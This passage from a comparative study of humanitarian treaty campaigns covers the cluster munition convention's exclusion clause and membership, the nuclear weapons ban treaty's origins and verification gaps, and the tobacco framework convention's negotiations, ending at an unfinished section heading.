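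The Red Cross had long called for an end to "inaccurate and unreliable" cluster munitions. Borrie's *How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won* (2008) describes how France, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Britain used this phrase to argue that accurate and reliable ones should be legal. The Red Cross delegation objected sharply, telling the conference that the phrase described what was wrong with the weapon and was not meant as a test for exemptions. The description applied to the vast majority of existing models and to nearly all that armies had ever used.

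Delegates easily filled two of the blanks, agreeing to exclude munitions that release things like flares, smoke or chaff, and those that produce only electrical or electronic effects. The like-minded states had to fit every exemption they wanted into the one remaining blank.

### The M85 study

The strongest candidate for that space was the M85, an Israeli-made bomblet that several like-minded states owned and that British artillery had fired in Iraq in 2003. Some versions carry a self-destruct device meant to blow up a bomblet that does not explode on impact. Its supporters claimed a failure rate of only one or two per cent.

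Three specialists tested that claim in *M85: An Analysis of Reliability*, published just before the Vienna conference. They were Colin King, an independent bomb disposal expert and former British soldier; Ove Dullum of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment; and Grethe Østern of Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian organisation active in the campaign. They compared data from the Norwegian government's test firings with a survey of areas of southern Lebanon where Israel had used the M85 heavily in 2006.

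Dullum had presented early results at a Red Cross meeting in Montreux in April 2007. He reported that the failure rate in Lebanon was probably above five per cent, which clearly conflicted with the Norwegian tests. In the finished study, the rate was close to ten per cent. At that rate, about a hundred of every thousand bomblets would be left unexploded on the ground, compared with the ten or twenty implied by the advertised rate.

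At Montreux someone asked Dullum why armies could not test under more realistic conditions. He paused and replied that Norway would then have a large problem with unexploded bomblets. The same audience pressed a Swiss procurement official to explain why his country was confident in its Israeli-made M85s. He eventually conceded that it was because workers in Switzerland had assembled them.

The study came from one side of the debate, since Norwegian People's Aid wanted a ban and Norway was leading the process. Its field evidence concerned one type of bomblet in one war. But that bomblet, the M85, was the model the other side had chosen to defend, and the test data came from a government that had once believed in reliable cluster munitions. At Montreux, the states that owned cluster munitions had flatly denied that there was a problem and offered little argument.

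In Vienna the three authors explained how such bomblets work and how they fail, and their presentation made a strong impression on many in the hall. Some states still requested exemptions in Dublin five months later, arguing that self-destruct devices were a sufficient reason. After Vienna, though, few delegates would accept a government's word about a failure rate, and the final treaty does not use failure rates.

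### From one blank to five conditions

The like-minded states came to Wellington in February 2008 determined to write their proposals into the draft. Don MacKay, the New Zealand ambassador in the chair, refused and put the proposals in a separate compendium. The conference's declaration made the draft the "basic proposal" for the final talks, which would give it an advantage if those talks came to a vote. A large group of mostly developing countries, including Costa Rica, Indonesia and Lebanon, took the opposite side from the like-minded states and wanted no exclusion for explosive submunitions. The core group nicknamed them the "teetotallers".

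Meanwhile, the CCW's experts were trying to agree on a definition by consensus. Their one-page draft of January 2008 contained forty bracketed passages, which could be combined in more than fifty ways.

The final negotiation opened in Dublin on 19 May 2008. MacKay ran the talks on the definition in open meetings attended by the Red Cross, UN agencies and campaigners. He went through each proposed exemption, questioned its sponsors about the effects on civilians, and often asked King for a technical opinion. By 22 May he had a draft with four conditions. In the second week the negotiators added a minimum weight, which Norway had proposed and the coalition and France supported.

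The result is Article 2(2)(c), the treaty's main exclusion clause. The treaty first defines a cluster munition as a conventional munition that releases explosive submunitions weighing less than twenty kilograms each. A munition escapes that definition if it meets all five of these conditions, which *Cluster Munitions* sets out in full:

1. it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
2. each submunition weighs more than four kilograms;
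3. each is designed to detect and engage a single target object;
4. each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism;
5. each has an electronic self-deactivating feature, which makes it harmless if it fails to explode.

The first three conditions limit the harm during an attack, and the last two limit the danger from duds. An inspector can count submunitions, weigh them and examine their electronics, whereas a limit on the failure rate would have depended on whose tests the members believed. Without the minimum weight, a manufacturer might have fitted nine tiny bomblets with sensors and claimed the exemption.

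Two artillery shells show how the clause works. The French Ogre shell scatters 63 bomblets of 244 grams each over 10,000 to 18,000 square metres. The German SMArt 155 carries two submunitions whose sensors search for a vehicle to attack.

| Condition | Ogre | SMArt 155 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than ten submunitions | No: 63 | Yes: two |
| Each over 4 kg | No: 0.244 kg | Yes |
| Each engages a single target | No: they cover an area | Yes |
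| Electronic self-destruction | Has a self-destruct device, but it has already failed three conditions | Yes |
| Electronic self-deactivation | Makes no difference | Yes |
| **Result** | **Banned** | **Not banned** |

Sensors alone do not exempt a weapon from the ban. The treaty bans the CBU-97, an American bomb that also uses them, because it does not meet all five conditions.

Many people in Dublin disliked the clause. Supporters of a total ban opposed it on principle, and some campaigners complained that the coalition's negotiators had given away too much by helping to shape it. Borrie thinks the complaint had no merit, and it soon faded. The negotiators had made the exception narrower than it would otherwise have been, and the ban now covered nearly every cluster munition in the like-minded states' stockpiles.

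Britain's change of position shows how the loose phrase of 2007 worked. Its delegates fought hard for the M73, a bomblet fired by rocket from attack helicopters. On the opening day, nine retired senior officers wrote to *The Times* urging the government to give up the weapon, and British newspapers followed the talks closely. On 28 May Prime Minister Gordon Brown announced that Britain would support a ban on all its cluster bombs. *Cluster Munitions* describes governments like Britain's as "rhetorically entrapped" because, having accepted civilian harm as the measure, they could not find a respectable way to reject the result. The retired officers probably made the retreat easier by undercutting the claim that the army needed the weapon.

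### Article 21 and the American allies

The United States refused to attend, but many of its allies were there. They worried that their soldiers could be prosecuted for joint operations in which American forces used cluster munitions. American officials encouraged this worry. Stephen Mull of the State Department claimed that the treaty would keep US warships from helping after natural disasters, since most American units had these weapons in their inventories.

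A Swiss ambassador led the talks on this point, with fewer than twenty delegations in the room. The allies won protection for joint operations. Britain also wanted members to be allowed to "host" states that engaged in the banned activities, because it was legally responsible for American bases on its territory that probably held cluster munitions. Most states saw this as a loophole. The conference president, Dáithí O'Ceallaigh, produced a text without the word "host", and Britain accepted it.

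Under Article 21, members and their soldiers "may engage in military cooperation and operations" with states outside the treaty that might do what it forbids its members. The treaty also forbids members to help anyone carry out a banned act, and it does not make clear how far a soldier in a joint operation could go. The coalition criticised the article sharply. On the last day of substantive talks, its representatives asked O'Ceallaigh to define the ban on assistance more precisely. Canada refused to reopen the text and he made no change, but the coalition still campaigned for the treaty.

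To keep the support of American allies, the conference accepted vague wording in Article 21 about what members may do in military operations with non-members, but it kept the definition exact. The Irish team knew it could get a treaty without Britain, but it expected that other allies with stockpiles would then find it harder to join. By September 2024, 24 of NATO's 32 members had signed or ratified the treaty.

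Arms shipments to Ukraine have since tested that vagueness. ThePrint reported that some of the cluster munitions the United States sent there apparently passed through Germany, which is a member of the treaty. Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of the campaign's yearly survey, reports that in August 2026 the State Department told Congress of a plan to send nearly 50,000 more from Türkiye through private companies, including some from Bulgaria, which is also a member.

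### Members, producers and users

The treaty passes the first test because it is a binding text in force. The 107 governments in Dublin adopted it on 30 May 2008, and it entered into force on 1 August 2010, according to the website of the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026) reports that it has 112 members and that twelve other states have signed but not ratified it. The landmine treaty has fifty more members.

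The treaty's members include former producers and users such as Britain, France and the Netherlands. Forty-two members have destroyed all the stocks they declared, a total of 1.49 million munitions containing 179 million bomblets. But all eighteen states that still make cluster munitions, or reserve the right to, are outside the treaty, including China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States.

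The loose phrase also brought in some governments that did not stay. Egypt and Finland unexpectedly endorsed the Oslo Declaration in 2007, but neither has signed the resulting treaty. Poland and Romania, which refused even the loose wording, are still outside the treaty, and the campaign's researchers have found evidence of new cluster munition production in both countries.

Researchers have not confirmed any case of a state using, producing or transferring cluster munitions after it joined the treaty, according to Mines Action Canada (2026). The one open case is in Mali, a member, where someone used cluster munitions in May 2026 and investigators could not establish who. These findings come from the campaign itself, but a member's use of the weapon in war would be hard to hide from journalists and hostile governments.

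The situation has worsened outside the treaty. The campaign's researchers counted at least 1,063 casualties in 2025, making it one of the worst years since their survey began. Ukraine, where both sides use cluster munitions, accounted for 927 of them. Iran, Myanmar and Thailand have also used the weapons since mid-2025.

For years, US behavior looked like evidence that cluster munitions were stigmatized. Although the United States was fighting in several countries, it had used them only once since 2003, in an unacknowledged strike in Yemen in 2009. Petrova (2018), in *Weapons prohibitions through immanent critique*, argues that the landmine and cluster munition treaties both restrained American policy and undermined its legitimacy. But Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions states should uphold ban treaty* (2025) records at least seven US transfers to Ukraine announced between July 2023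 and October 2024. In September 2025 the United States signed a three-year contract to buy new cluster munitions from Israel, whose last known manufacturer had stopped making them. That December, it and Russia cast the only votes against the yearly UN resolution supporting the cluster munition treaty, the first time the United States had voted against it.

If stigma restrained the United States, it limited the country's own use of cluster munitions more than its supply of them to an ally in a large artillery war. Reports that American or Israeli forces used cluster munitions in Iran remain unverified.

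### Lithuania's withdrawal

Lithuania was one of the 25 states that issued a joint declaration on cluster munitions in November 2006. In July 2024 it enacted a law approving its withdrawal from the treaty, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions new use transfers test international ban* (2024), and it left on 6 March 2025. It was the first state to leave a humanitarian disarmament treaty, according to the Cluster Munition Coalition's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025). At least 47 countries condemned the decision.

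Tamar Gabelnick, the coalition's director, warned of a domino effect and pointed to the landmine treaty, which five states have since left. Of those five, only Lithuania had belonged to the cluster munition treaty. Estonia, Finland, Latvia and Poland had never signed it, so the ban has less support along that part of NATO's border than a single withdrawal suggests. Norway has stayed in both treaties.

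Some campaigners have begun to adjust their arguments to governments' security fears. *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a guide from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic based on interviews with fourteen campaigners, concedes that humanitarian arguments alone may not persuade policymakers. It suggests adding that a ban keeps harmful weapons out of an enemy's arsenal. That argument is weak in Lithuania, whose likely enemy never joined the ban.

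## A detailed disarmament plan replaced by a simple ban in the nuclear campaign

Unlike the cluster munition campaign, which had made its demand more exact, the campaign against nuclear weapons simplified its demand over time. Campaigners started with a draft treaty of more than seventy pages that scheduled the destruction of every warhead, and later replaced it with a short ban that states without nuclear weapons could adopt on their own.

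### The Model Nuclear Weapons Convention

The Lawyers' Committee on Nuclear Policy, an American group, released the Model Nuclear Weapons Convention at the United Nations in April 1997, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A consortium of lawyers, scientists and disarmament experts revised it ten years later. Costa Rica and Malaysia asked the UN to circulate the new version, which makes up most of the United Nations' *Letter dated 17 December 2007* (2008).

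The drafters wanted to show that abolition was practicable, so they set out the steps in order.

| Years after entry into force | Main steps | Warheads left to Russia and the US (each) | Warheads left to China, France and the UK (each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Declare all weapons, material and facilities; take weapons off alert; stop production | No limit | No limit |
| 2 | Remove weapons from deployment sites and warheads from missiles and aircraft | No limit | No limit |
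| 5 | Dismantle weapons; destroy or convert missiles and aircraft | 1,000 | 100 |
| 10 | Put all weapons-usable material under international control | 50 | 10 |
| 15 | Destroy the rest | 0 | 0 |

The plan's deadlines and warhead numbers were in square brackets to mark them as unsettled. A new agency would police the schedule. It could send inspectors to a suspected site at twelve hours' notice, and only a three-quarters vote of its executive council could stop them. Individuals would have a duty to report violations even where secrecy laws forbade it, and anyone in danger for doing so could claim asylum in another member state.

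The declarations and inspections were supposed to follow standards in a Verification Annex. The convention refers to this annex throughout, but the drafters did not write it, so the most detailed plan that campaigners had produced left its hardest technical part for later.

The convention's greater weakness was that it would take effect only when the nuclear weapon states and all other "nuclear capable" states had ratified it, with at least 65 ratifications in total. Any of the required states could therefore hold up the plan by not ratifying. Other states could waive the condition and bind themselves early, but a timetable for dismantling arsenals would have little effect on states without nuclear weapons.

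### Why ICAN changed its demand

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) grew out of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), a federation of doctors that won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985. In 2005, Ron McCoy, a Malaysian obstetrician and the federation's co-president, proposed a campaign like the one against landmines. Many colleagues were sceptical because governments valued nuclear weapons, unlike landmines, as instruments of power. ICAN began in Australia and launched formally in Austria in April 2007, according to the Nobel Prize's *International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons*.

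ICAN copied the breadth of the landmine campaign, and by late 2022 it had 652 partner organisations in 107 countries. But at first it wanted governments to negotiate a convention like the model convention, rather than copying the landmine campaign's demand. According to ICAN's timeline, UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon called the model a "good point of departure" in October 2008. An ICAN strategy from August 2010, cited in Borrie, Spies and Wan's study of the later treaty's origins, still aimed at a convention.

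A convention had support in the General Assembly, which had called for negotiations every year since 1996. The problem was that the states that owned the weapons ignored these calls, and the campaign had no way to make them attend.

The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises five nuclear-weapon states and obliges its members to negotiate towards disarmament. In May 2010, the final document of a regular NPT review conference expressed concern about the humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons. Potter (2017), an American specialist on non-proliferation, sees this little-noticed phrase as the foundation of the ban treaty. Non-nuclear governments could now discuss what the weapons do to people, for which they needed neither the nuclear-armed states' permission nor their technical knowledge.

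Some veterans of the cluster munition campaign concluded that a nuclear ban need not wait for the nuclear-armed states. In May 2012, Richard Moyes and Thomas Nash, who had pressed that campaign to demand a ban and now worked for the British organisation Article 36, publicly argued for a new approach to disarmament. That summer, Tim Wright of ICAN told a Japanese newspaper that the nuclear campaign would pursue a ban with smaller willing nations and would have a treaty within a few years. Miyano (2017), in *ICAN achieves early vision of creating nuclear weapons ban treaty*, admitted finding it incredible that Wright had been right. Article 36 (2014) set out the legal case, arguing that a treaty made without the nuclear-armed states would still have significant practical and normative effects.

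The new demand was much simpler than the convention because it left out the schedule, agency and inspections for eliminating the weapons, but it was just as precise about what to ban. Nobody seriously disputes whether a given warhead is a nuclear weapon, so campaigners did not need the years of work on definitions that cluster munitions had required.

### The quarrel inside the movement

The change hurt people who had worked for the convention since the 1990s. In IPPNW's *How to get out of the Nuclear Swamp* (2015), long-standing IPPNW campaigner Xanthe Hall described an email in which an old friend called the convention a "fairy tale" and a "distraction". Hall had previously heard such words mainly from governments that wanted to dismiss the idea. ICAN's steering group and staff were promoting the ban. The split was roughly between younger and older campaigners, though Hall was one of several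 older ones who supported the ban.

There was a reasonable case for keeping the convention as the demand. A ban that no nuclear-armed state joined would not remove any warheads, and most governments that backed abolition still expected those states to take part. Hall replied that campaigners had been "banging at the wrong doors", asking smokers to introduce a smoking ban when they should have been mobilising non-smokers. She conceded that nobody had evidence that a ban would lead to abolition any sooner, but she expected it to stigmatise nuclear weapons as chemical weapons were stigmatised. The use of chemical weapons in Syria had caused an outcry and a drive to eliminate them.

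One reader of her post predicted that the United States would block every attempt to negotiate a convention, mostly through delay and empty promises, so progress would come only in forums where it could not do so. Another said Germany had begun to speak openly of a convention only when it became worried about a ban. If so, the ban made the older demand for a convention look moderate, but one campaigner's impression of one government is weak evidence.

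The movement held together partly because members could support a ban now and a convention later. Hall still considered the convention, or something like it, everyone's final goal. In 2013 the Basel Peace Office issued a campaigners' manual for a new UN working group on disarmament, with a summary of the model convention in the annexes.

### Three conferences and a pledge

Norway hosted the first international conference on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons in Oslo in March 2013, with ICAN as its official civil society partner. Relief agencies told delegates that no organisation could give adequate help after even one nuclear explosion. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States had jointly decided not to attend.

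A new Norwegian government soon lost interest, and Mexico and Austria took over. Delegates from 146 states met in Nayarit, Mexico, in February 2014, and 158 states came to Vienna that December, including the United Kingdom and the United States for the first time. By then the discussions had widened to include accidental explosions and the law of war.

At the end of the Vienna conference, Austria issued what became the Humanitarian Pledge. Beatrice Fihn, then ICAN's director, recalled in her *Address to the opening session of the First Meeting of States Parties* (2022) that governments endorsing the pledge called for measures to "fill the legal gap for the prohibition and elimination of nuclear weapons". The pledge did not mention a ban treaty, so a government could sign it and still prefer a convention, but it was widely understood as a step toward a ban. *The New Treaty* (2017), from UNIDIR,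 the UN's disarmament research institute, describes it as a thinly veiled call for a prohibition treaty.

The nuclear-weapon states and many of their allies answered that a ban was premature and that disarmament should go "step by step". They wanted to start by bringing the 1996 nuclear test ban into force and negotiating an end to the production of bomb material. UNIDIR notes that both efforts had made little progress since the 1990s, which made it hard to present them as the faster route.

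### Negotiating under majority rules

In 2016 the General Assembly set up another working group, which met in Geneva and did not need consensus. In August, when members seemed close to a compromise, Australia, which relies on American nuclear protection, unexpectedly demanded a vote on the report. The majority then recommended that negotiations begin in 2017. In December the Assembly approved the negotiations by 113 votes to 35, with 13 abstentions.

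The resolution placed the negotiations under the Assembly's rules of procedure, so no state had a veto. It scheduled about four weeks of sessions, from 27 to 31 March and from 15 June to 7 July 2017 (Caughley and Mukhatzhanova, *Negotiation of a Nuclear Weapons Prohibition Treaty*, 2017). The president was Elayne Whyte Gómez of Costa Rica, which had brought the model convention to the UN twenty years earlier.

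No nuclear-armed state came to the New York talks, and most European states stayed away, which Mukhatzhanova calls unusual for talks on a humanitarian treaty. In Dublin in 2008, the states that owned cluster munitions had fought over every line of the exclusion clause, but in New York nobody was defending a weapon of their own. This made an absolute ban easy to agree on, but it also meant that nobody in the room could say which inspections a nuclear-armed state would accept.

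Algeria and Cuba accepted a prohibition treaty but still made proposals that reflected the old goal of a full convention, and Malaysia reminded the conference that it had long championed one, according to the Arms Control Association's *Key Issues in Negotiations for a Nuclear Weapons Prohibition Treaty*. The preamble of the resolution that set up the talks had acknowledged that a world without nuclear weapons would need additional measures for their verifiable destruction.

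The deadline limited how much the negotiators tried to include. After the March session, NTI, an American non-proliferation organisation, observed that delegates preferred to avoid overly technical questions so that they could agree on a text by July. It correctly predicted that they would "kick the verification can down the road".

ICAN kept its own contribution small. Borrie and colleagues note that it submitted only two working papers, while its members and partners independently submitted about eighteen. A member that cared most about the victims of nuclear tests could argue for them under its own name, so the coalition did not have to negotiate a common position on everything.

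The conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons on 7 July 2017 by 122 votes to 1. The Netherlands, the only NATO member that had taken part, voted against it, and Singapore abstained. ICAN won the Nobel Peace Prize that October.

### What the text settles and what it leaves open

Article 1 is as absolute as the landmine ban. Members may not develop, test, produce, acquire, possess, stockpile, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. They may not help or encourage anyone else to do these things or allow another state to station nuclear weapons on their territory. The article has no exclusion clause, and the treaty does not define "nuclear weapon".

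The text is less clear about indirect involvement. Some participants wanted it to ban the financing of nuclear weapons and their transit through members' territory, but the negotiators included neither ban. Members can therefore disagree about whether a bank that lends to a missile manufacturer is giving help that Article 1 forbids.

Article 4 gives a nuclear-armed state two ways to join. It can destroy its weapons first and then let inspectors confirm that none remain, a route modelled on South Africa's experience. It can also join while it still has them, but it must then take the weapons out of operation immediately and, within sixty days, submit a plan for the "verified and irreversible elimination" of its whole nuclear weapons programme. The state must negotiate the plan with a "competent international authority" (text reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies,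 2026), and the members then approve it at their next meeting.

The treaty does not name that authority. Its members can designate one later, and they have to work out for themselves how inspectors would count warheads without learning how to build them. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reports that at their first meeting, in Vienna in 2022, they gave any nuclear-armed state that joins ten years to destroy its weapons, with a possible extension of up to five. The Arms Control Association's *The First TPNW Meeting and the Future of the Nuclear Ban Treaty* reports that they also debated how to establish a verification body. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban faces first test of progress amid rising risks* (2026) reported that governments were still seeking a way to verify disarmament at their first review conference in November 2026.

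### Would more detail have helped?

Critics say that a disarmament treaty with no inspectors cannot disarm anyone. France, the United Kingdom and the United States announced on the day of the vote that they did not intend to "sign, ratify or ever become party to it". Some opponents think the treaty does harm. The American Society of International Law's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* quotes the charge that the treaty "risks undermining the existing international security architecture".

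The critics are right that the treaty as it stands cannot remove a warhead, but its lack of detail doesn't explain why the nuclear-armed states stay out. A far more detailed proposal was available for twenty years, and they never agreed to negotiate on it. They reject the treaty because they want to keep their weapons, and a verification annex would not change that. An annex written without them would probably need rewriting anyway, since they have the knowledge that an inspection system must both use and protect.

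The treaty has no inspectorate and no agreed method of verification, so if a nuclear-armed government decided to join, the negotiations that the drafters avoided in 2017 would begin then. The lack of a verification system also gives reluctant governments a credible reason to stay out. The Netherlands cited weak verification when it voted no, but it also said that the treaty conflicted with its NATO obligations, which would have kept it out even if the inspections had been perfect.

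Supporters reply that the treaty is meant to stigmatise the weapons first, and elimination can follow. Hall's comparison with chemical weapons only partly supports this. The 1993 treaty banning chemical weapons has its own inspectorate, and Russia and the United States both joined it and destroyed their declared stocks, so stigma was not the only factor. The supporters' claim is also hard to refute, because they can always say that stigma needs more time. Even so, its early effects should be visible in what nuclear-armed states do or among those who help them.

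### No coverage, some pressure

The treaty has been in force since January 2021. At the end of November 2026 it had 75 members and 26 other signatories, according to allAfrica's *Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer* (2026). These 101 states are a majority of the world's countries.

None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the ban treaty, and neither has any state that hosts another country's nuclear weapons, so it covers no existing nuclear weapons. Nearly all its members had already given up the right to such weapons under the NPT. For them, the treaty mainly adds a ban on assistance and stationing, and duties towards victims.

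The nuclear-armed states have shown no restraint that anyone could credit to the ban treaty. More than 12,000 warheads remain, and the president of the General Assembly told the review conference that the total was expected to grow. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026 without a successor. The ban treaty did not cause any of this, but a strong stigma against nuclear weapons should have made it harder.

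Supporters have better evidence about investors. In January 2018 ABP, the large Dutch pension fund for public employees, announced that it would sell its holdings in makers of nuclear weapons and tobacco. One of its tests for excluding a product was whether a global treaty aimed to eliminate it. A yearly survey by ICAN and the Dutch peace group PAX counted 338 financial institutions with substantial investments in nuclear weapons producers in 2021, and 260 in early 2025. The count comes from campaigners, and the value of the shares and bonds these institutions held rose in the final year. Divestment on this scale signals disapproval but does not make it noticeably harder for the manufacturers to raise money.

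Allied governments showed limited interest in the treaty and then pulled back. The Arms Control Association's *States-Parties Meet on Nuclear Arms Ban Treaty* reports that Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden observed the 2022 meeting, although Germany told the delegates that it "cannot accede" because the treaty would conflict with its NATO membership. Germany and Norway did not attend the third meeting, in March 2025. The Arms Control Association notes that Japan was also absent, despite strong pressure at home after the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize went to Nihon Hidankyo, the organisation of atomic bomb survivors. Russia's war in Ukraine is the most likely reason for the European retreat, and it outweighed any influence the treaty had.

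People in US-allied countries are more favourable to the ban treaty than their governments are. A 2020 study by Baron, Gibbons and Herzog found that about three-quarters of Japanese adults surveyed wanted Japan to join. A 2021 study by Onderco and colleagues found that Dutch support was much stronger if NATO allies and the nuclear-armed states joined too.

The treaty's members have also influenced what international bodies study. The UN General Assembly has set up an independent scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, after two members, Ireland and New Zealand, led a proposal for it. IPPNW (2026) describes the panel's work as the UN's first comprehensive study of the subject in nearly four decades. The World Health Organization is updating its assessment for the first time in more than thirty years.

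### The first review conference

Members of the ban treaty met in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that they adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus. A few months earlier, the NPT's review conference, which includes the nuclear-weapon states, had ended without an agreed outcome for the third time in a row. Consensus is easier for the ban treaty's members to reach because the states that would object have not joined.

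The declaration challenges "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies", according to Jiji Press' *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). It also promises dialogue with states outside the treaty. ICAN's account, reprinted in nuclear-news' *Exciting conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review* (2026), describes a plan for recruiting more members and says that more countries took part than at any earlier meeting. The UN registered a thousand participants from private organisations, who held more than eighty side events.

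The conference made the most progress on help for people harmed by nuclear use and testing, which Articles 6 and 7 of the treaty require. BASIC's *Preparing for the First Review Conference* (2026), a briefing from a British think tank, had called such help a key test of whether the treaty does more than prohibit nuclear weapons, and warned that too much attention to procedure could delay real assistance. Members agreed to a voluntary mechanism for cooperation and assistance but postponed the international trust fund that would help pay for it. Most of the world's largest aid donors, including Germany, Japan and the United States, have not joined the treaty and have no duty to contribute.

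## A general treaty with details added later in the tobacco campaign

The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, chose a framework convention for tobacco so that governments could accept general duties first and add exact rules when they were ready. The Council of Europe has since used a framework convention for AI. The negotiators of the nuclear ban, by contrast, put off the question of inspections because they lacked the time and knowledge to settle it.

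### Why WHO chose a framework

The idea for a tobacco treaty came from two American specialists in health law, not from a campaign. Allyn Taylor had argued that WHO should use its constitutional power to draft binding treaties, a power it had never used. In 1993 she and Ruth Roemer decided to apply her argument to tobacco, as Roemer, Taylor and Larivière (2005) recount in *Origins of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*. Two years later they gave WHO several options and recommended a framework convention followed by protocols. Some WHO officials resisted at first, but in 1996 the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's member states, voted to go ahead.

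Environmental law supplied the model. Taylor and Bettcher, in *WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, explain that such a treaty usually also records the agreed facts and sets up institutions through which members keep meeting, so that they can add protocols as the science improves or political agreement grows. Their best example was the ozone convention with its Montreal Protocol. World consumption of the main ozone-destroying chemicals fell from 1.1 million tonnes in 1986 to 160,000 tonnes in 1996. The 1992 climate convention was a less encouraging precedent, since the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which set emissions targets under it.

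Of the two reasons for waiting, only governments' unwillingness to act applied to tobacco. Taylor and Bettcher wrote that the evidence against smoking was much firmer than the evidence behind many environmental treaties. In *20 Years of FCTC*, Alfred Munzer, a doctor and campaigner, calls the framework convention the most flexible tool in international law but warns that it can be "too general and too flimsy" to support immediate action.

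As the talks opened, Patricia Lambert, legal adviser to South Africa's health minister, said governments could either write a strong treaty that some countries might find difficult to sign or settle for a looser one (Health-e News, *Tobacco control*, 2000).

The Assembly had launched the process by consensus in May 1999, when a record fifty countries offered political or financial support. A working group prepared draft elements, and a negotiating body open to all WHO members met six times in Geneva between October 2000 and March 2003. WHO's constitution allows the Assembly to adopt a treaty by a two-thirds vote, so no state had a veto. The negotiators still sought consensus, which gave reluctant governments considerable leverage.

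### A coalition formed around a draft

Campaigners had started the push for a landmine ban, but on tobacco they organised around a process that WHO had already begun. They created the Framework Convention Alliance in 1999. By early 2004 it had more than 200 member organisations in 93 countries, according to *Controlling Big Tobacco* (2004), a campaigner's account in Multinational Monitor. A second, overlapping network of more than 75 groups focused on the tobacco companies' conduct. The Alliance eventually grew to more than 500 groups, including human rights and consumer organisations (Huber and Arendt-Manning, *WHO FCTC*, 2025). It renamed itself the Global Alliance for Tobacco Control in 2022.

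The Framework Convention Alliance had no equivalent of "ban landmines". In October 2000 it welcomed governments' commitments to negotiate a "strong and specific" convention (Framework Convention Alliance, 2000), but that phrase names no particular measure. Smoking has many causes and remedies, and members cared about different ones.

One issue of the coalition's newsletter, the Alliance Bulletin (2003), covered a range of concerns. Laurent Huber, the Alliance's director, wrote in Spanish about cigarette smuggling in Colombia, where 25 of the 32 departmental governors were suing Philip Morris. He wanted packs to carry marks showing their origin and destination. Another contributor described, in French, how companies in Senegal sent young women to hand out gadgets to teenagers. An American group, Infact, attacked the United States' record on treaties. The newsletter noted that the views were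 the writers' own.

Alliance members could disagree about priorities and still work together because they could all criticise WHO's draft. They proposed replacement wording, held lunchtime seminars for delegates and published a newsletter every day of the talks. Judith Wilkenfeld, a member of the steering committee, said the Alliance worked by "total consensus and complete respect". The campaign made its demands precise clause by clause, as it commented on a text that governments had to finish anyway.

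Campaigners feared that companies would cite a weak treaty to justify weak national laws, so they wanted the text to set minimum standards that countries could exceed. They got this in Article 2.1, which encourages members to go beyond what the treaty requires.

Campaigners had less success with trade. From the second round, Hatai Chitanondh, a Thai delegate who worked closely with them, proposed wording that put health above trade, and the American delegate rebutted him every time until the last round. Campaigners then lined up outside the meeting room with signs telling the Americans to go home. After that, he recalled, the Americans kept quiet and left a few other tobacco-friendly countries to oppose him. The final text has no explicit clause on trade. Mamudu, Hammond and Glantz (2011), in *International Trade Versus Public Health During the FCTC Negotiations, 1999-2003*, attribute the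 omission to a political compromise. Some health advocates accepted it because they expected health to win later trade disputes anyway.

The Alliance also relied on shaming governments. A "death clock" in Geneva counted the people tobacco had killed since the working group first met, and had passed 13 million by February 2003. The newsletter gave a daily Dirty Ashtray Award to the most obstructive government and an Orchid Award to the most helpful. On 19 February it gave the ashtray to China and the United States for opposing campaigners' access to the informal sessions. It withheld the orchid because its editors, shut out of those sessions, did not know who deserved it. Some governments evidently minded the awards, since they complained about them in the plenary, but the United States regularly won the ashtray and showed no public concern.

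### The quarrel over advertising

Campaigners wanted a total ban on tobacco advertising, promotion and sponsorship, and about fifty African states, Australia, New Zealand and part of Asia supported them. China, Japan, Russia, the United States, most of Latin America and the European Union opposed it. Brazil, Germany and the United States argued that a ban would violate their constitutions. Observers suspected that Japan's government had a financial motive, because it owned a large stake in the country's biggest cigarette company.

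WHO's secretariat told delegates that only three countries had total bans on tobacco advertising. In the newsletter, Clive Bates, director of the British group ASH, replied that this missed the point, because most countries with good bans allow small exceptions, such as price displays in shops or advertising within the trade. He proposed a general prohibition that each country would apply "in accordance with its national constitution", followed by a short list of exemptions that it could write into its own law. Cluster munition campaigners later had more success with a similar structure, in which they sought to ban everything and made states argue for each exception.

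Others in the same issue were less accommodating. Huber and Véronique Le Clezio accused a minority of rich countries of sabotaging the total ban and holding the talks hostage. Theodor Abelin of the World Federation of Public Health Associations listed phrases to remove from the whole draft. One was "or other measures", which appeared about a dozen times and, in his view, let governments avoid effective measures. Another was "in accordance with national law". He argued that a treaty is supposed to change national law, so existing law should not limit it.

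Abelin lost most of these fights. Both phrases appear throughout the final text, which WHO (2003) sent to the Assembly that April. Article 13 is closer to Bates's version. Each member must introduce a comprehensive advertising ban within five years "in accordance with its constitution or constitutional principles", and a member whose constitution rules out such a ban must restrict advertising instead. This exception is narrower than one based on national law would have been, because a government can amend a statute far more easily than a constitution. But the treaty appoints nobody to check whether a government's constitution really rules out a ban.

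### Who weakened the text and who defended it

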